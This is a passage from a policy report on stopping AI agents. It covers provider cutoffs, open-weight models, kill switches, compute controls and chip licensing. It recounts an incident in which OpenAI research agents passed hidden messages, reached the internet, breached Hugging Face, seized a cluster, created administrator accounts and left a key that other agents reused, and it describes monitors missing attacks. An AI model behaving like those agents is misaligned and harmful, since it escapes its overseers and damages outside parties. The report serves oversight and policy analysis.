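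OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when the date arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how others may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI appears to have got better terms without disconnecting anyone, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

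If OpenAI had completed its cutoff of Cursor, programmers could still have used its models in the editor at standard prices by entering their own API keys, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI would have ended its contract with the intermediary while still serving many of the same people. This might have improved control, since OpenAI would have had a direct account for each of them.

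### How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents

In all four cases the provider knew which customers or model it wanted to act on. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long it can take to find that out. The agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment, so OpenAI was the developer, provider and operator, and needed nobody's permission to stop them. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

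| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did | What others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and got onto the internet | An internal team saw some of this | |
| 27 June | Explored the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal software store that they had taken over | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests | The store's maker learned of the flaw on 6 July |
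| 8–13 July | Got onto the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack | |
| 16–17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Alert at 12:03 UTC; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
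| 21 July | | | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI first contacted the company as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Its report dates that inquiry to 17 July, while the programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July.

Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew the agents needed to be stopped. The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests about 205 hours later. Only five and a half of those hours, or 3%, came after the alert on 19 July. A faster shutdown after that alert would have made little difference to Hugging Face, but the breach could have been prevented if the alert had come sooner or if OpenAI had made a different decision about an earlier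 alert.

OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the agents' improvised message board and decided that the test did not have to stop. A team had noticed the board a month earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn of it or grasp its importance. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response.

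The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so stopping them there stopped the attack. The agents had used other people's machines and accounts, including a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, but only to relay traffic and store files. If they had installed an open-weight model on one of those machines, as agents did in Palisade's tests, that model could have kept running after OpenAI stopped its own.

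Even on its own computers, OpenAI took several days to finish the shutdown. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, the company had reports that every job using the same family of models was off, but it later found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

The agents had also left behind a signing key, which agents running a different internal model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator access. A lab that stops an agent therefore has to look for what the agent stored or changed, or another agent may continue from there.

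The incident is weaker evidence about the agents that customers use, because OpenAI had switched off many of its product safeguards to measure what its models could do in a cyberattack. When it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's own agents were less supervised than its customers' agents, even though OpenAI had more power over its own.

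### Emergency procedures at the labs

After the incident, OpenAI changed how its staff must respond to alerts. Its monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and notifies staff when it finds signs of dangerous behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

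The rule now requires responders to have a reason to let an agent continue, whereas they would usually need a reason to stop it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, found that the activity was real, and let the test continue. Under the new rule, that finding would not justify continuing if someone had classed the alert as severe. On 19 July, a pause within half an hour of the alert would have come by about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents copied hundreds of stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's cloud systems.

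Software can still do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI also aims to send its notifications within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so an hour could pass between the discovery and the pause. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the notification, and on tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once. Eventually, it wants the most serious cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

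The rule also depends on the monitor raising an alert. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's figures are less reassuring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of them every time, 20 never, and the other 12 only sometimes. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour gets through. Still, a deadline for responders doesn't help when an attack never triggers an alert. METR also spent three weeks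 attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

These procedures mostly deal with agents inside a lab. A customer's agent is harder to pause safely because the lab may not know what task it would interrupt. Some companies now sell operators their own off switch. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It could help an office stop a toner assistant quickly, but only if the office had installed the product and noticed the problem.

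Stopping everything at once is harder. Axios points out that no single button can shut down a large system, because it runs on many computers. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, says there is no public record of any lab rehearsing a full shutdown. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to require rehearsals, and its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests switching off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months.

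A five-minute rehearsal would probably be too short to test whether agents come back in an altered form, but it could show whether a lab knows where all its models are running. OpenAI's discovery of one more version on 29 July suggests that a lab may not know. Rehearsals would also reveal which hospitals, banks or power companies depend on a model without a backup. Representative Ted Lieu is promoting a bill that would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when an AI model escapes its developer's control, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report posted by his office.

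### Substitutes, stolen keys and dependants

An operator who switches to another model after a refusal loses only the difference in capability between the withdrawn model and the next best one. That difference may be nothing for buying toner, but it could be large for finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. A cutoff is most useful against tasks that only one or two hosted models can do, and it becomes less useful as competitors catch up, particularly once an open-weight model can do the same job.

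Providers could reduce this problem by all refusing the same customers, but each has a commercial reason to accept customers the others turn away. An OpenAI employee hinted that his company would take on OpenClaw's users as soon as Anthropic raised their costs. Discussions of slowing AI development have run into the same difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that see a need to slow down but feel unable to do it alone.

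Stolen keys make it harder for a provider to know who is using its model. If a thief's agent uses the office's API key, the provider's records show the office as the user. Cancelling the key stops the thief, but it also stops the toner assistant, and the thief can look for another key, which may not be hard to find. The agents in the July incident came across 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a single public dataset. A sudden change in how an account is used may reveal a theft if the provider is watching for it and the thief doesn't imitate the owner's usual activity.

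Resellers create a similar gap, because a company that buys access to a model and sells it on may be the only one that knows the final customers. The provider may see all their traffic as coming from one account. A large cloud company will probably help, as AWS did with Fable 5. A small reseller that has never checked its customers' names can't identify the one behind a harmful agent, so the provider must either tolerate the agent or cut off all the reseller's customers.

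Any cutoff broad enough to be certain to work will also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A cutoff may stop an agent halfway through a task, which can do more harm than lost time. For example, an assistant that orders toner might lose its model after paying but before recording the payment, then order the same cartridges again when it restarts.

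Advance notice reduces this harm. OpenAI allowed six months for GPT-5 and proposed 76 days for Cursor, while OpenClaw's users had less than two days and Fable 5's had none. But a warning that gives an office time to move its assistant to another model also gives a criminal time to do the same. Providers can give notice when they withdraw a model for commercial reasons, but when an agent is already causing harm, they have to act first and deal with the effects on innocent customers afterwards.

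## Whether a published model can be withdrawn

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all the measures in the previous section. Operators who download the weights need no account, so the developer can't identify them and has no key to cancel. Their prompts stay on their own machines or on a rented server, where the developer can't watch for misuse. If the toner assistant runs on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Z.ai doesn't know the assistant exists.

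The refusals the developer trained into the model come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often remove those refusals easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Operators can also weaken them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. An office that trained its assistant on old purchase orders might unknowingly make it easier to misuse.

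Permanence also benefits operators, because no provider can change or retire a model they have downloaded. AISI counts this as an advantage of open weights. An assistant running on such a model would have been safe from a shutdown like the one OpenAI scheduled for GPT-5.

### Remedies after release

Suppose a developer learns, a month after publishing a model, that it is far better at breaking into computers than the developer's tests had shown. The developer could start by asking Hugging Face, where most open models appear, to take the files down. That would stop new downloads from the site and hinder any agent that tried to fetch weights for a new copy of itself, as some did in Palisade's tests. But everyone who had already downloaded the files would keep them and could post them elsewhere under another name, as happened with ARTEX's code. Removal after a month might therefore achieve very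 little, though it might have achieved a lot in the first hour.

The developer could also publish a new version with better safeguards. Operators who worry about misuse would probably install it, but anyone who wanted the dangerous abilities would keep the old one.

Revoking a model's licence stops only people who obey licences, so a law firm that received notice would probably stop using the model but a thief would not. Often the developer cannot revoke the licence, because some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant permission permanently. Licences that restrict use are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited this.

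Pressure on the companies that serve the model can stop more agents. In arrangement C, if the hosts stopped selling access to the model, at the developer's request or on a government's order, every agent that relied on them would stop until its operator found a host in another country or downloaded the weights. A host that only rents out machines may not know which models its customers run. Arrangement D has no such company to pressure. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that developers lose control when they publish, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

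That leaves deletion, which would have to be almost perfect. A population of self-copying agents can shrink even if some survive, but with weights a single surviving file is enough to start again. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each of them deletes it with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. On average ten copies would survive, and the chance that none did would be

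0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%.

The assumed rate of deletion is absurdly generous, since many owners would refuse.

Even a developer that never published its model would struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Training leaves copies on many machines, as well as checkpoints, which are saved versions from earlier stages of the run. A tamper-proof log of every authorised copy would not prove that every copy was gone, because someone might have extracted the weights through a side channel, such as the physical signals that a chip gives off while it works. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider, so an inspector can't simply trust it. Barnett wants governments to monitor inference and also to keep watching the developer of a dangerous model for stolen weights, but he warns that even this might start too late.

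Barnett thinks authorities might still stop weights from spreading further if they have been shared only with a small group, although verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. He considers a release almost impossible to reverse once thousands of strangers have downloaded the model.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

The most capable models have usually been closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private. A provider can withdraw an ability only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

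The comparison for a single model is less precise than that average suggests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

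AISI measured the gap on cyberattacks, where a long lag would matter most to defenders. It gave 70 short tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, testing skills such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. The two models also attacked simulated networks. On one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

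AISI estimated the gap from these results at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't a leader at such work even when it was released. The networks also had no active defenders.

AISI warns against applying its figures to abilities other than cyberattacks. It also doesn't claim to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The first evidence since then suggests they haven't yet. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

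| Published | What the researchers compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | Cyberattacks, two Chinese models (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

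Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is the source of every figure except AISI's and the one from May. The figures don't form a single trend, because the tests differ. The lag may still be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months for Chinese developers. One reason is that they have less access to American chips. Another is that American labs are making it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

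### What the gap implies

Because of these lags, an ability that a lab can withdraw today may be impossible for anyone to withdraw within a year, and perhaps within a few months. This nearly happened in the summer of 2026. On 27 July, 45 days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. According to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to pass Fable 5 on a leading coding ranking. Moonshot could not switch off Kimi K3 the way Anthropic had switched off Fable 5. However, the US government was worried about cyberattacks, and the joint test found Kimi K3 far behind in that area.

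An open-weight model can do harm even if it is less capable than the best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could have exploited the flaws in the meantime.

AISI treats the gap of four to seven months as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That is enough time to patch a browser many times, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. A legislature that waited for a hosted model to show a dangerous ability would probably pass its law after an equivalent model had become available for download.

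If governments want to keep an ability from spreading this way, they need a rule that applies before publication, because afterward the developer can no longer decide who uses the model. Such a rule might require safety tests, limit who may download the weights, or forbid publishing models above some level of danger. It would not affect models that are already public, and it would fail if someone stole the weights.

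The tests would also have to allow for later improvements from better harnesses and fine-tuning, since a model that passes in June might fail the same test in December. A provider could then change or withdraw a hosted model. The developer of a published model has to leave a margin before release, and nobody knows how large it should be.

### The dispute over limits on release

The main argument for limiting the publication of model weights is that it can't be undone. A developer that wrongly keeps a safe model private can publish it the following month, but one that wrongly publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake. This justifies asking for more evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model through a server, but it doesn't justify keeping every model private, because delay also has drawbacks.

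Developers apply no common standard when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek published, with few constraints, an update to its R1 model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic warned of, so R1 may have been less of a risk. But one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally dangerous model.

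Opponents of limits point to the uses of open models. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Companies can run an open model without sending confidential documents to a provider, and they can adapt it to their work. Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI calculates that, at the developers' listed prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far.

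The US technology industry argued for open weights in two letters in July 2026, when the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, and by 28 July it had 133 signatories. OpenAI joined after publication, but Anthropic did not sign. According to Huxiu, the signatories argued that open weights make it easier to enter the market, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also feared that a ban would set a precedent that could later harm American open models. In the other letter, two days before this one was published, 179 startups warned that a complete ban could put many of them out of business. They said that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models.

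Many of the signatories have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people run these models. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has a stake because it competes with these models. The letters mainly oppose bans based on a model's country of origin. Irreversibility instead supports a release rule, which could apply the same tests to every developer and leave most models unrestricted.

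The attack on Hugging Face that same month gave the opponents their best example. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A closed model may be less useful in such an emergency. Investigators must show the model the attacker's commands and code, and its safeguards against hacking may block the request because they can't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Huxiu similarly describes Chinese models as able to do defensive work that closed American ones can't complete. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send its stolen passwords and customer records to another company.

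Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who studies AI risk, thinks this is overstated. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defenses.

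One successful defence shows that a release rule could harm defenders, but not which of them is right about the overall balance. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, so a strict limit on such abilities might have kept Hugging Face from getting the model it used. Supporters of a limit would need to give defenders an alternative, such as quick access to a closed model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has given selected organisations this kind of access to Mythos Preview, but a company outside that group could hardly wait for approval while under attack.

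### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers release a model more widely as they provide better evidence that it is safe. Most models, including many that are already public, could remain open to everyone. For a model above some threshold of danger, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as medical databases like the UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. National AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

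The developer could close the sandbox at any time, because it works like a hosted model. But a download for approved researchers gives each of them a copy, and one leak would make the model public. This happened in 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted them on a public forum within about a week. Stricter checks and fewer recipients would reduce the risk but also make the programme less useful to research.

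A developer could instead try to make the weights safer before publishing them. Özcan and colleagues describe training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. They regard both as early-stage. Nobody yet knows whether unlearning would withstand a determined effort to train the knowledge back in.

Governments have so far done little to require any of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. It recommends safety measures before release, and its drafters recognised that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor afterwards. In the United States, a voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that the scheme does not seem to cover open models so far, although nobody can withdraw those if a later review finds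 a problem.

### Action on Chinese models

By mid-October 2026, the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies need a licence to export certain goods. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach: bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation, and support for American competitors. In November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*), which could slow the training of new Chinese models.

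A complete American ban would be of limited use against harmful agents. It would affect hosts in the United States and companies that obey the law, including the startups that signed the July letter, but an attacker abroad could keep using the same weights.

China could do more about future releases, because the developers are within its jurisdiction. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness, which some observers took as support for publishing weights. His next point was the need for security and control, and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet settled on a balance between the two.

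By November, China had moved towards controlling AI exports. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Ministry of Commerce published a draft in October that would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". The same month, CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

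Several companies changed their releases while the ban was still a draft. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. An operator who wants that model for an agent now has to call it through a provider, which can refuse. But Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, and operators can still run the earlier models they have downloaded. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take those back.

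## Computing hardware and cloud hosts as a control point

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it needs a machine to run on. So when the model's developer can't stop an agent, whoever makes, sells or hosts the machine might be able to. This could help in arrangement C, where the operator rents a server, and perhaps a little in D, where the operator owns one.

Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) calls it detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that officials can find it, keep people from using it and measure how much they use. A few factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and manufacturing machines those factories need. He thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips that buyers already have.

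Large training sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power, far more than an agent needs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the biggest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households.

### How much hardware agents need

The weights of the leading open models take up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a common type of server holds eight of them:

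8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

The weights fit in one server, leaving 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If a server draws about 10 kilowatts, a round figure, it uses as much electricity as eight households on the comparison above, and a cluster of 10,000 chips uses as much as 10,000 households. An electricity company would notice the cluster, but a single server could run unnoticed in an ordinary office.

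Regulators regain some control when somebody wants to run many agents at once. Suppose 1,000 agents work all day under these assumptions:

- They all use a model with 1 terabyte of weights, on servers like the one above.
- Each agent produces 20 tokens per second on average, day and night.
- A server that handles many agents together produces 2,000 tokens per second in total.
- Reading the agents' inputs takes no time, and the operator keeps no spare machines.

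The two speeds are illustrative guesses, not measurements. On these figures the agents need

1,000 × 20 / 2,000 = 10 servers, or 80 chips.

If a server processed only 500 tokens per second, they would need 320 chips, and at 10,000 tokens per second they would need 16. The true number is probably higher than the formula gives, because agents read a lot of text and 100 agents sharing a server would have only 1.28 gigabytes of working memory each, which may be too little for a long task.

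Even at $1 to $2 an hour per chip, the price quoted earlier for an older model, 80 chips would cost $1,920 to $3,840 a day. An order that size is noticeable, and somebody has to pay for it. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that running open-weight models at scale still takes specialised chips, usually in central clusters, and costs more than most people can afford.

The estimate is very different for agents that do little. If the toner assistant makes a dozen calls a day and gets 500 tokens back each time, it uses 6,000 tokens a day. One server could produce about 173 million tokens a day, enough for 28,800 such assistants if their calls were spread evenly, again assuming that reading input takes no compute. Control over compute therefore works best against large fleets of busy agents and does little against a single agent with a stolen credit card.

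### What regulators and hosts could do

| Measure | What it could do about an agent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Reveal who rents the machine | Partial; a new US rule targets customers in barred countries |
| Cutting off a customer | Stop everything on the rented machine | Available to hosts now |
| Detecting the kind of work | Show that a cluster runs inference, or which model it runs | Prototypes |
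| Location checks on chips | Show where the machine is | In use on over 100,000 chips; a US bill would require checks on exported chips |
| Chips with renewable licences | Stop the machine when the licence expires | Proposal, with prototypes of some parts |
| Metered licences for agents | Stop the agent when its budget runs out | Mathematical model |

Hosts usually have a customer's billing details, but these may belong to a shell company or the owner of a stolen card. An identity-check rule would make hosts verify who a customer is before renting out chips, as banks do before opening an account. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on such schemes was moving too slowly.

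The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is a step in this direction, though for another purpose. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports the department's concern that a company barred from buying American technology could rent it from a data centre in a third country. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves restricted countries. A data centre would have to know where its customers come from but not what their agents do, so a fraudster from a permitted country could still rent a server.

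Customers can also avoid scrutiny by dividing their work among several hosts. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and worry about it mainly for training, where the separate clusters must keep exchanging updates. New methods have cut that traffic up to 500-fold, and the machines that trained one model over the internet synchronised only every 38 minutes. Structuring is even easier with agents, because copies of a finished model don't need to communicate at all. The operator of the 1,000 agents could rent one server from each of ten hosts, and none of the hosts would see an unusual order unless they shared information.

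Once a host knows which customer is responsible for a harmful agent, it can suspend the account and shut down the machine. This needs no new technology, and a government can order a host within its jurisdiction to do it. But an operator with a backup of the weights can move to another host and might have the agent running again within an afternoon. If the operator has died, the agent would probably stay offline, though the host would eventually have shut it down anyway when nobody paid the bill.

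### Recognising what a cluster is doing

A host can usually see how much power and network traffic a customer uses without reading the customer's data. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns of use, so monitoring could in principle distinguish them. Barnett's regime depends on this, but he says the methods have to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand governments' attempts to fool them. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could help, but states that still didn't trust the results might demand to see every workload.

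A more exact method is workload attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of which model ran and how much compute it used. This could show that a cluster was running a banned open-weight model. But as Chandra and colleagues point out, attestation cannot show whether the result of a computation was harmful. A server would produce the same kind of record whether the model was ordering toner or writing fraudulent emails.

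Distinguishing training from inference is of limited use against agents already deployed, because permitted and harmful agents both run inference. To tell these agents apart, the host would have to read their prompts, and companies would lose much of the privacy that leads them to run their own models.

### Finding out where chips are

Location checks are further along because the US government wants to stop companies from smuggling chips to China. The simplest electronic method measures delay. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most

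200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

Extra delay can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine.

Nvidia's version, called Fleet Intelligence, uses communication delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia also plans to inspect shipments in person. Barnett gives the same figure, 100,000 chips, for a single large training run. Nvidia has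 not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks on exported chips a legal requirement. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering the Act on 3 December (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

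The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's decision to make some customers install Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that at least a software version works.

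The bill may still allow fairly weak checks. A version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move illegal chips before an announced visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but this criticism doesn't depend on detailed legal interpretation.

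For control over agents, the bill's scope matters more than the quality of its checks. It covers exported chips, so an agent on a server in Ohio would be outside it. A chip running an agent in an approved data centre in Singapore would pass every check, because it would be where it was supposed to be. Officials could use location data to find the building where an agent runs, but only after learning which chip it runs on.

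### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a stronger measure, offline licensing, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. As Chandra and colleagues describe it, a chip would run only with a digitally signed licence stating how much computing the chip may do and when the permission ends. The chip would check the signature itself, without contacting anyone, and stop when it reached either limit. To continue, its owner would need a new licence.

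The scheme would reach arrangement D, where no host or model provider can help. Officials wouldn't have to find the operator's machine, because they could refuse to renew its licence. Smuggled chips would also stop working eventually.

The delay depends on the length of the licence, because a chip that works offline can't receive a cancellation and runs until its licence expires. If every licence lasts 30 days and officials decide at a random moment to stop a particular chip, it would run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. Daily licences would cut the average to half a day, but a short failure at the issuing office could then shut down hospitals and banks along with the toner assistant.

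Whoever holds the signing key could also switch off everybody else's computers, so thieves may try to steal it and governments may be tempted to misuse it. Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among several parties or leaving it with a regulator or an escrow agent. No product includes this hardware yet, although researchers have prototyped parts of it. A mandate would probably apply only to new chips, so the H200s in use today could keep running agents until they fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

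Chandra and colleagues adapt offline licensing, which authorises a chip, to authorise a particular agent for a limited period. Each licence would specify the model, how much compute it may use, the dates when it may run and the rules it must follow. To decide whether to renew a licence, people affected by the agent would spend units of a special currency for or against renewal.

To keep rich participants from dominating, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

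S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters spend only 20 units in total, but they score (5 × √4)² = 100, while the opponent scores (√36)² = 36. The opponent would have to spend 100 units to match them. If the supporters' lead is large enough and a separate safety check approves, the agent gets a compute budget that grows with the lead, up to a fixed safety ceiling. The agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue, which keeps small changes in opinion from switching it on and off.

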